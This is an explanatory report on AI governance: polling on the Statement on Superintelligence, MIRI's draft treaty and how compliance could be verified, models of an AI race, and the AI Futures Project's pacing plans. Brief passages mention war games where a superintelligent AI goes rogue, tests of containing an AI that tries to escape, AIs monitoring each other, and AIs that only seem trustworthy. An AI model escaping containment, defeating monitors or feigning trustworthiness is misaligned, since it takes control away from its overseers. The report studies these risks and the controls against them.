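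Signatories also disagree about what evidence should persuade the scientists. Bengio wants researchers to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", through misuse or goals of their own. Russell describes the statement as a request for "adequate safety measures". Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and would accept a very low but nonzero risk. A developer could meet Russell's standard with a good safety case, but the kind of testing described earlier could never show that a system was incapable of harm.

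The Statement's wording requires scientists to agree that superintelligence "will be done" safely, so they would have to trust whoever was building it as well as the technical findings. A researcher might think a safe design existed but doubt that a company racing its rivals would follow it.

Two existing bodies could be asked to judge whether there is a scientific consensus. One is the group of about 100 experts, chaired by Bengio, that summarises the evidence on the most capable AI in the International AI Safety Report. The other is a 40-member scientific panel that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Both are meant to inform governments without recommending policies, and neither has a procedure for declaring a consensus. Because Bengio signed the statement, developers might reject an unfavourable finding from his group, but a favourable one would be more convincing. The UN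 panel's mandate excludes military AI, even though an army might be the first to attempt superintelligence.

Governments could adapt either body. They would have to specify what level of risk counts as safe, what majority is required and how members would be chosen. Even then, reaching a judgement might take a long time. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded in 1988, first called human influence on warming "unequivocal" in 2021, and it had far more measurements to work with than a panel on superintelligence would have.

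### Who could give the public's consent

The statement doesn't explain how the public would show its buy-in, or which public it means. Everyone would be exposed to the risk, but the polls that FLI and most others cite cover the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. A poll is cheap and could be repeated in many countries, but respondents bear no responsibility for the result, and their answers change with the wording of the questions.

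An American election would be hard to read as a decision about superintelligence, because voters choose between parties on many issues at once. In September 2026, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Voters could decide the question directly in a referendum, but the United States has no national referendums, and AI companies could outspend their opponents in the campaign.

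Democracies usually consent to something dangerous through their legislatures, whose members can question scientists, attach conditions and change the law if new evidence arrives. A bare majority would hardly amount to the "strong" buy-in the statement calls for, though a two-thirds majority might. Voters may not think Congress speaks for them on AI, however. In *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025), 24% of respondents wanted Congress to oversee AI, slightly fewer than chose the technology industry (28%) or state governments (26%).

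Many people would rather leave the decision to experts. Respondents to the Bryson Gillette poll most often named international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations as the bodies that should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. Technology companies came fourth, although people who knew least about current AI put them first. A trusted scientific finding might therefore persuade much of the public.

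### What lies behind the 64%

FLI's headline result was that 64% of Americans don't want superintelligence until it is safe, or at all, and only 5% support the status quo. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 2,000 adults online from 29 September to 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The firm described "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks. It told respondents that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks, and that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks.

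The 64% combines 30% who thought nobody should ever develop such AI with about 34% who would allow it once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Only the 34% hold the position in the statement, though Hardin's press release attributes it to all 64%. If the 30% never changed their minds, public support for developing such AI could not rise above 70%, even if every scientist were in favour.

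The 5% figure also understates support for the status quo. It counts only people who want development "as quickly as possible", which the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) equates with the status quo. "Normal business processes" describes the status quo at least as well, and 16% in total were content with one or the other. A fairer comparison is 64% to 16%, which is still a large majority against building superintelligence under present conditions.

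The same poll found 73% support for slow, heavily regulated development and 64% support for an immediate pause until developers prove safety. Many people must have supported both, even though there would be no development to regulate during a pause. Of those polled, 58% thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to.

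Bryson Gillette asked about superintelligence again in September 2026. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. The question and the sample had both changed, so the drop from 64% to 58% doesn't show that opposition fell.

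Independent pollsters have mostly asked about speed instead. The AP-NORC survey that Labow describes is among the most reliable, because it recruited its 2,140 adults by random sampling and reached some by telephone. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% thought too slowly, and about a quarter were happy with the pace. Most Republicans (54%) and Democrats (76%) said "too quickly". Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives 71% for a similar question in an Economist/YouGov poll that May. The AIMS survey had found 49% in 2023. Concern has probably grown since then, although comparing different pollsters' figures is an unreliable way to measure a trend. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) repeated its question, and the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74%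 in March 2026.

Wanting AI to slow down is a much weaker position than wanting a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

### How answers change when caution has a price

Several pollsters have tested whether people still favour caution when it might have drawbacks. For Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Gallup asked about slower progress. Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters about competition with China in December 2025. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports an August 2026 question about innovation. In an older poll, America's New Majority Project asked people for their view again after they had considered the threat of China leading the world in AI.

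| Poll | Choice offered | Caution | Speed or light rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
| Balara | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Rutgers University | Regulate strictly because of the risks, or minimally to promote innovation | 59% | 25% |
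| America's New Majority Project | Limit AI development, or develop it as quickly as possible, after considering China | 50% | 33% |

Only the last of these measured a change of mind. Thinking about China raised support for the fastest development from 19% to 33%, but half still preferred limits. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* likewise found in April 2026 that a majority would choose stricter rules even if America might lose its lead. People do care about that lead, and RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes public opinion as broadly in line with the White House's view of a race. But they seem to care more about control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten people in the AP-NORC survey thought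 it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

These questions are vague about what people would lose if AI development slowed. "More slowly" could mean a month or thirty years, and none of the choices in the table mentions a cure that would arrive too late for someone in the respondent's family. Bostrom's case for an early launch is based on that kind of loss, so the polls don't show how the public would respond to his argument.

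Support for a ban depends even more on the alternative offered than on China. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels to choose between several pairs of policies. When the alternative was no regulation, they favored banning systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, they rejected the same ban by 66% to 21%. Yet 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. A politician could cite this survey to claim either that most voters want a ban or that most oppose one. The safest conclusion is that most want proof of control before anyone builds superintelligence, and would let ordinary AI continue under strict rules.

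### Whether the conditions are too vague to meet

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, was a thoughtful critic of the statement. Mowshowitz recounts Ball's argument that any practical version of the ban "would not feel nice to sign" and that signatories were avoiding the hard part. Ball said he would have kept quiet if they had opposed superintelligence for ever. He objected to the condition about safety because he couldn't see how existing AI research could continue under it.

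Tegmark replied that campaigners were right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. The writer Scott Alexander defended vague statements, saying they let people discover how many others share their view and then work out a plan. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, called the statement basically common sense and agreed that it wasn't a detailed policy.

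The statement's vagueness helped get both Bannon and Rice to sign, and a public statement doesn't need the precision of a law. But a ban with vague conditions for lifting it is riskier than a vague ban on child labour, because nobody expects child labour to become safe. A government that adopted the statement's wording as law would have to devise the test for lifting the ban later, under pressure from companies that wanted to pass it and campaigners who wanted them to fail.

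PauseAI has tried to specify more exactly what to stop. It would restrict general models that have more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), are trained with more than 10^25 operations, or are expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. This restriction is clearer than a ban on superintelligence but much broader, since today's leading models are far more capable than GPT-4.

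### How a ban could become permanent

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met the two conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever. Bostrom similarly worries that fear of AI could grow until all development became taboo. There is a small precedent in gain-of-function research, where a funding pause with a planned end was followed some years later by a prohibition with no condition for proceeding.

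PauseAI proposes announcing in advance that development may resume when "provably safe" AI becomes possible. It would ban only the largest general models, so people could keep using narrow AI for tasks such as medical diagnosis. Russell denies that the Statement on Superintelligence is "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because developers could go ahead once they had adequate safety measures.

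These replies work only if someone can meet the conditions. If Mowshowitz is right that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe, PauseAI's condition would make the ban permanent without anyone having chosen that. The ban could also block the research needed to lift it, since scientists may need to study more capable systems to learn how to control them. PauseAI would let regulators approve particular training runs whose safety they could assure. If that isn't possible, it suggests trying to use other technologies to augment human intelligence, which could take generations.

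Some signatories wouldn't mind a permanent ban. The actor Stephen Fry calls superintelligence "a frontier too far", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari considers it completely unnecessary because controllable AI tools can help people more safely. If Harari is right about the tools, a ban that lasted too long would do much less harm than Bostrom fears. Governments could also limit the harm by requiring a new vote every few years to keep the ban.

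### Who would hold the power to enforce it

Ball also objected that a ban would need a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. He argued that without worldwide coordination, someone would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, and that a body strong enough to prevent this could itself become dangerous. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed the criticism and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

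Alexander questioned Ball's assumption about the form enforcement would take, and asked why such enforcement would be worse than doing nothing. Mowshowitz objected that Ball and Krishnan presented only two choices, an all-powerful global body or superintelligence at the first opportunity. Another participant pointed out that countries already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power. Supporters of a ban can add that superintelligence might give its owner more power than any inspector would have. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 65% thought this danger was a good reason not to build superintelligence.

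PauseAI opposes putting all AI development into one organisation, which it says would create a single point of failure. It wants an international treaty with economic sanctions for countries that break it and, in extreme cases, military intervention. A treaty addresses the danger of a monopoly on AI but only partly answers Ball, because whoever decided when to use military force would also have enormous power. How much force the treaty would need depends largely on how easily its members could detect a forbidden project.

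## The draft treaty to halt superintelligence, and how compliance would be checked

In November 2025, a month after the Statement on Superintelligence, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published a draft treaty to put such a ban into practice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would halt the development of more capable general AI, potentially for decades.

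The halt would begin once governments signed the treaty, not after a specified accident or test result. The draft acknowledges that neither American nor Chinese leaders were worried enough to sign in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a shorter guide to the draft, suggests that a frightening near miss or a surge of public support could change that quickly.

### What members would give up

The United States and China would have to join first because they lead the field. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A deal that bound only these two countries might last a couple of years. The United States and China would form an Executive Council in which each had a veto, and other states would join the treaty without a vote on the council, at least at first. An inspectorate called the Coalition Technical Body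 would track chips, monitor their use and update the technical limits. Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No one could safely test for that, so the treaty limits the computation used in training. Training a model with more than 10^24 operations would be illegal. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check the developer's code and data. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 operations would apply to further training of existing models, because no one can recall models already released for download.

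These limits are well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train another on that scale. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set limits on training. MIRI's was the strictest, and the other three set their bans at 10^25 or 10^27 operations.

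Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, would have to be in a registered and monitored facility. Owners could retain ownership of their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. That many chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods for general AI, training spread across many sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Governments would have to monitor some of this work and ban the rest, along with teaching or publishing it. Research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. The main precedent offered for these restrictions is a 1946 American law that makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private. Courts have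 never settled whether that law is constitutional.

### Violations, withdrawal and the end of the halt

A member accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. If the explanation didn't satisfy the others, they could ask for a challenge inspection, and the accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours. The draft allows up to 20 of these a year in each country, the same number Washington once demanded in the test-ban talks. But the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious weakness, because the treaty is meant to reassure those two countries about each other.

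Punishments would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, even in a country that had never signed. The attacker would have to state publicly what would make it stop, and other members would agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that states would take such action anyway, as Israel and the United States did against Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, and that written rules make the threat clearer and harder to abuse. The threat would be much less credible between the two founding members, since both have nuclear weapons.

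A country could leave the treaty after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply. The proposal acknowledges this problem and cites North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. It suggests that members could install switches that let each side permanently shut off the other's chips.

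The conditions for proceeding are only a sketch. They may include a record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) over several years, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious project under global monitoring. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power. The Executive Council would decide by consensus whether to change the treaty, so either country could keep the halt in place however good the evidence for lifting it. Researchers could build a record on existing systems, but the halt, like the ban in the Statement on Superintelligence, could block some of the research needed to end it. Leaders might also lift the halt too early because they feared a secret project more than an open one.

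### Finding the chips

Inspectors would first have to locate the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million existing chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. But inspectors could know who owns a chip without knowing where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

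Satellites are good at finding large sites. One automated classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts (enough for about 10,000 H100s) and missed all four that used less. Smaller sites need less conspicuous cooling equipment and look like ordinary buildings. Training a model there also takes longer. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis with the timetable in the draft treaty.

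| Cluster size (in H100s) | Time to reach the banned 10^24 operations | What outsiders could see | Target for registering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | An enormous power supply | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Cooling towers on an oddly small building | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Air-cooled chillers like a hospital's | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | A 12-metre container | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Nothing distinctive | Year 2 |

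The main text of the treaty gives governments only 120 days to register every covered cluster, but the paper's own timetable suggests that members would miss this deadline. Police and inspectors would have to rely on sales records, compulsory declarations and visits to find the smaller clusters. These methods already exist, but there is no international register. Smuggling also makes the records less complete. The paper estimates that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China.

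New chips are much easier to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced processors, three firms make the specialised memory, and a single Dutch company makes the machines needed to print the chips. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory and follow them to a registered site. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that the American government, exporters or independent auditors could introduce in about a year to establish where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. Avellar and Grunewald designed the checks for export controls but think they could also help to monitor an international agreement.

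### Watching the data centres

Once a site is on the register, inspectors must ensure that nobody removes chips or brings in new ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to do something similar at nuclear plants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes tamper-evident cameras, along with checks on a building's design to help rule out a hidden room full of computers. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), rate joint monitoring of a data centre's entrances and perimeter as highly feasible and expect it to take less than two years. Many data centres already have suitable fences and cameras, so much of the work would be agreeing to share them.

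Uranium enrichment has few legitimate purposes, but the same AI chip can run a chatbot or train a forbidden model, so inspectors also need to know what the chips are computing. The simplest method is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. With current techniques, chips must exchange far more data to train a large model than to run a finished one, so slow connections would prevent training while leaving existing services available. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes experiments at MIRI that confirmed this difference on real chips. In 2026, a company called Amodo built a prototype of a device that limits the connections.

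A more informative method would record everything that enters and leaves a cluster. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose placing devices called network taps on every cable. Each tap would record a hash of the data, a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint because even a small change to the data produces a different one. The hash wouldn't reveal the data, but an auditor could later pick part of the record and require the owner to send the original data to a secure facility, which would check that it matched the fingerprint and that the work was legal.

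Auditors would need to check only a small random sample. If the rules were broken 1% of the time, about 300 checks would give a 95% chance of catching at least one violation. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from MIRI's governance team, recommends building on this approach because engineers could add the equipment to existing data centres quickly. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, in a version posted on LessWrong, warns that checking only totals, such as how many operations went into a model, would not catch a determined cheat. Taps for this purpose are still at an early stage. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes researchers planning small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts.

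In the longer term, chips could help check compliance by reporting their location and workload, or by shutting down unless a regulator regularly renewed their licence. Cloud companies already use chips that can prove what software they are running, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a substantial, though narrowing, gap between that technology and one that could withstand tampering by a government that has physical possession of the chip. No one has built a prototype of a system that would require several countries to approve a training run. The draft treaty cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, after which manufacturers would still have to produce new chips or adapt old ones.

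The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that these methods together could make it possible to check rules on data centres "within a few years" if governments make a serious effort. The treaty could take effect sooner, because owners would have to switch off any cluster whose activity inspectors couldn't determine, and inspectors can confirm that a building full of chips is idle. Better technology would mainly make the halt cheaper by letting more chips stay in use.

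### Researchers, whistleblowers and spies

Checking research is harder, because a new algorithm can start as an idea in one person's head. The draft treaty estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that perhaps a few hundred of them are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and no government could monitor them all.

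The IAEA already interviews staff at nuclear sites, and in the 1990s an international centre paid Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. Neither practice needs new technology, so governments could copy both as soon as they passed the necessary laws. But interviews might reveal less than hoped, because the draft treaty lets a researcher's own government supervise them. People who knew about a secret project would be unlikely to mention it in front of the officials running it.

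Under the draft treaty, whistleblowers could report through anonymous channels, and member countries would offer them and their families asylum. Existing nuclear inspection agreements contain no such protection. Paying informants was also considered, but governments might see this as bribing their citizens to betray them.

Inspectors would also have to make sure companies didn't use existing AI to do forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that many companies already use automated filters to detect dangerous requests and could easily add AI research to the list. Proving to foreign inspectors that the filters covered everything would be much harder. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they thought existing models were not obviously able to speed up research much. They warned that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, as AI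 improved.

Finally, the United States and China would each check compliance with their own spies and satellites. Both countries already have these, although outsiders don't know how small a data centre an intelligence agency can find. Members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their arms treaties. The inspectorate would have to share everything it learned with the United States and China.

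A proposal from Uppsala University (2026) would create an AI inspectorate modelled on the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. That organisation loses expertise because its staff must leave after seven years. Its inspection rules from 1997 still work because chemical weapons have hardly changed, but AI inspectors would have to revise theirs continually because, according to the proposal, AI capabilities are expected to advance every 6 to 24 months.

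### Small projects and better algorithms

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verification would fail first at finding hidden chips. They think a government could conceal a site with 10,000 H100s, and possibly one with 100,000, though that would be difficult. A cluster of 10,000 is only about 1% of the chips that may be unaccounted for, but it could perform 10^26 operations in four months, a hundred times the treaty's limit. Their estimates come from public research, so intelligence agencies may do better.

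Better algorithms would make smaller clusters dangerous. The draft assumes that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, close to the estimate Carlsmith cites. At that rate, a system that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. The 16-chip limit would have to shrink to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three, by which time inspectors would be looking for individual computers. A single breakthrough could also reduce the necessary computation suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

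The draft treaty would therefore restrict research, which the proposal admits is "normally a bad idea". The restrictions could be useful without stopping all progress. If the computation needed for a given system fell by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of three, a system that takes 10^26 operations today would stay above the limit for more than 11 years instead of four. But checks on research would be the treaty's least reliable form of verification, and the rest of the treaty would depend on them. Baker and colleagues point out that methods that monitor AI chips would stop working if people learned to train powerful models on thousands of ordinary home computers.

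### Why a rival might agree to stop

Critics of a halt often say that no country would stop voluntarily, because each would rather win. Suppose two countries are racing, and winning safely is worth 100 points while losing safely is worth 0. If both stop, each gets 50. If there is a catastrophe, each country loses 200 points, whoever causes it, and a catastrophe is equally likely whether one country races or both do. In each pair of numbers, country A's average result comes first.

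| | B stops, 10% risk | B races, 10% risk | B stops, 30% risk | B races, 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 50, 50 | −20, 70 | 50, 50 | −60, 10 |
| **A races** | 70, −20 | 25, 25 | 10, −60 | −25, −25 |

If both countries put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 70 points rather than 50 if B stops, and 25 rather than −20 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 25 points each, when they could have had 50 each by stopping. If they put the risk at 30%, A's best choice is to do the same as B. Racing against a country that has stopped now gives A only 10 points, so it would rather stop too. Stopping becomes the better response to a country that has stopped when the risk is above about 17%.

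Even at a 30% risk, A would race if it expected B to race, because stopping alone would leave the danger in place and let B win. A should stop only if it thinks there is at least a 47% chance that B will stop too. At a 20% risk, it would need to be 80% sure. Verification can provide that confidence, but it has to be more reliable when the two governments think the risk is lower. If B thought the risk was only 10%, it would race whatever A did, as Carlsmith concedes, and A's best response would be to race as well.

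In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result with a more detailed model. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. If the two countries are level and the winner takes everything, their formula implies that each would pause alongside the other if it thought a catastrophe was at least 1.6 times as bad as winning was good. Each would pause while the other raced only if it thought a catastrophe was about nine times as bad as winning was good. Both figures assume that a small lead counts for a lot, and they fall if the outcome of the race is less certain or the prize for winning is smaller.

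In an uneven race, the leader may be willing to pause while the country behind sees a chance to overtake it, much as the Soviet Union did when it resumed nuclear tests. Roussel and colleagues see limited room for a moratorium now but think fear of losing control is growing. Most of their evidence for that is from 2023 and 2024, and two of them work with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence.

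*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to the opposite conclusion. In its model, everyone suffers equally from a catastrophe whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when a country compares racing with letting its rival win. The same happens in the table when B races, because a catastrophe is then equally likely whatever A does, and only the prize affects A's choice. But if B stops, A can prevent the catastrophe by stopping too, so the harm does affect its choice. The two papers therefore differ mainly over whether a joint stop is possible, and a treaty with good verification is meant to make it possible.

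Earlier models help explain why trust matters so much. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that competing teams neglect safety, and that knowing more about a rival's progress can make this worse. Inspections might therefore do harm if they revealed a close race and the treaty then collapsed. Katzke and Futerman argued in 2025 that the race is a problem of trust, since both sides would prefer to hold back if each could rely on the other to do the same.

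The draft treaty also offers practical reasons to sign. Members could keep buying, making and using AI chips under supervision, while other countries would normally be unable to buy them. Members would also be less likely to face sanctions or an attack. Abecassis compares the agreement to the defensive alliances that former enemies have formed when facing an urgent common threat.

### Objections to the treaty

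The authors agree that their treaty is politically impossible for now, and propose reaching it in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack each other's power grids and hospitals, and would start counting their own chips. Next they would set up secure channels between officials and warn each other of large training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The early steps would be useful even if no treaty followed. But the authors also argue that every year of delay spreads more chips around the world and makes verification harder, so a gradual approach could come too late to work.

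Governments may also refuse to let a rival's inspectors into their data centres, some of which do military work. The draft offers sensitive sites more automated checks and less access for foreigners, though it acknowledges that unequal rules might look unfair. Lawfare describes a way for one country to run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result is genuine without revealing the data. This could protect secrets such as the design of a model, but it wouldn't help a government that wanted to hide how far behind it was, which was Khrushchev's reason for refusing nuclear inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal and political obstacles like these may stop verification before technical ones do.

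Carlsmith's worry about surveillance applies to this treaty too. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse their new powers over researchers and computers, but think the alternative is worse, because if a company built a controllable superintelligence, one to ten people might end up in charge of the most powerful technology in history.

The treaty's proponents acknowledge that a halt would delay useful AI, give up America's lead, and hurt industry and financial markets. Existing models and specialised medical AI would still be available, but Bostrom's case for an early launch depends on superintelligence curing ageing, which those tools may never do. They defend the halt by arguing that no other field would tolerate a 10% chance of extinction. That standard limits risk regardless of the benefits, and someone who accepted Bostrom's or Jones's calculations could reasonably reject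 it.

Others would rather wait for clearer evidence of danger, or pause only briefly while AI systems work out how to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues reply that no one can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that once a dangerous model exists, limits on training are no longer enough and inspectors must also control how people use it. They doubt that early AI systems doing safety research would be both trustworthy and capable enough to solve the problem quickly. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that allows a longer one, which leaders could shorten if the extra time proved unnecessary. Shortening it might be hard, because the United States and China would both have to agree, and a country that left on its own would lose its chips.

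## The AI Futures Project's pacing plans and estimates of how far slowing lowers risk

MIRI's draft treaty would keep new AI systems far below the current frontier, perhaps for decades. Daniel Kokotajlo and his fellow forecasters at the AI Futures Project would rather let AI continue to improve, at a speed regulators and safety researchers can keep up with. They set out this idea in July 2026 in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. It is a sequel to their 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which a race to superintelligence ends in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), also of the AI Futures Project, proposed rules in *How to pace the US frontier* that the United States could impose on its own companies first. They were responding to a letter in which more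 than 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked the government to help make pacing possible.

### A ceiling that rises in stages

The AI Futures Project recommends its preferred policy, Plan A, but doesn't expect governments to adopt it. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says the group puts the chance that governments adopt something like it at 5% to 20%.

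In the scenario, AI dominates the American election of 2028. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that a series of alarming advances then convinces the government it has lost control of the race. Slowing therefore depends on a president becoming alarmed, which could happen too late. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games, in which players take the parts of governments, companies and AI systems. The American and Chinese players quite often agreed to unplug their data centres, but usually after a superintelligent system had already gone rogue.

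The deal itself has two pauses with a period of pacing between them:

| Time in the scenario | Most capable AI allowed | Condition for going further |
|---|---|---|
| 2029, for about six months | Existing models, with no new training | Monitoring equipment is working at the data centres |
| Early 2030s | A ceiling that both countries raise together | Regulators judge that they can control the next systems |
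| From the mid-2030s | AI as good as top human experts in nearly every profession | Researchers know how to make superintelligence safe |
| About 2040 | Superintelligence | |

Each country would make these judgements for its own companies, with no global regulator, but the companies would have to publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres. They would keep the finished models' weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) private, so that terrorists and secret projects couldn't use them. A government that disliked another country's research could complain, bargain and finally threaten. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the plan, Tom Davidson describes a more centralised system in which a consortium of countries decides which published algorithms are too dangerous to use.

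Publication would also be the main way to detect danger, because academics and rival companies would study each new method and have good reasons to point out its risks. Even so, Kokotajlo worries most that regulators will approve a dangerous system by mistake, most likely in the first few years, when they have the least experience.

To reach the expert level, developers would have to show that they could contain an AI even if it tried to escape. AIs from different companies would monitor one another, and specialists would train other AIs to defeat the monitoring, then fix the weaknesses they found. Going beyond that level would require much stronger evidence, because these controls would not contain a superintelligence. Kokotajlo hopes researchers can eventually prove that a system will always behave as intended. If they can't, the second pause could continue as long as necessary.

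Alexander reports the group's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to achieve runaway progress. But he doubts that the deal would survive for many decades, since the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A deal with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 60% chance of lasting ten years and about a 21% chance of lasting thirty.

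The authors use the same reasoning against a complete halt, which they call Plan S. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes their view that even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so into another dangerous race. They would favour a halt if they thought the agreement was stable and more capable AI would do little for safety research. Researchers at MIRI disagree about an earlier step. Kokotajlo says they expect officials to approve AIs that only seem trustworthy, well before those AIs can help solve the harder problems.

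Plan A is slow only compared with a race. Companies could keep making copies of expert-level AIs during the second pause, and in the scenario the economy doubles every year while only 8% of Americans still have jobs.

### Four ways to pace American companies

Lifland and colleagues spent less than a week on their domestic proposals and call them tentative. They think the government could impose the simplest one today with almost no preparation. It would then adopt either the second or the third, and work towards the fourth.

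| Option | Rule | How officials would check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Temporary pause | No improvement to frontier models, including those a company uses only internally | All computing power must go to serving customers |
| 2. Shares of computing power | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research | Auditors inside the companies check the shares, and tests track AI capabilities |
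| 3. Older AI for research | Companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors identify which uses count as AI research |
| 4. Risk threshold | For example, less than a 1% existential risk per month | Independent assessors examine safety cases |

The authors would skip the first option, a pause, if catastrophic capabilities still seemed far enough away. Otherwise the pause would last until one of the next two options was ready. None of the four options has a fixed end date, and the authors hope an international agreement will replace them as early as possible.

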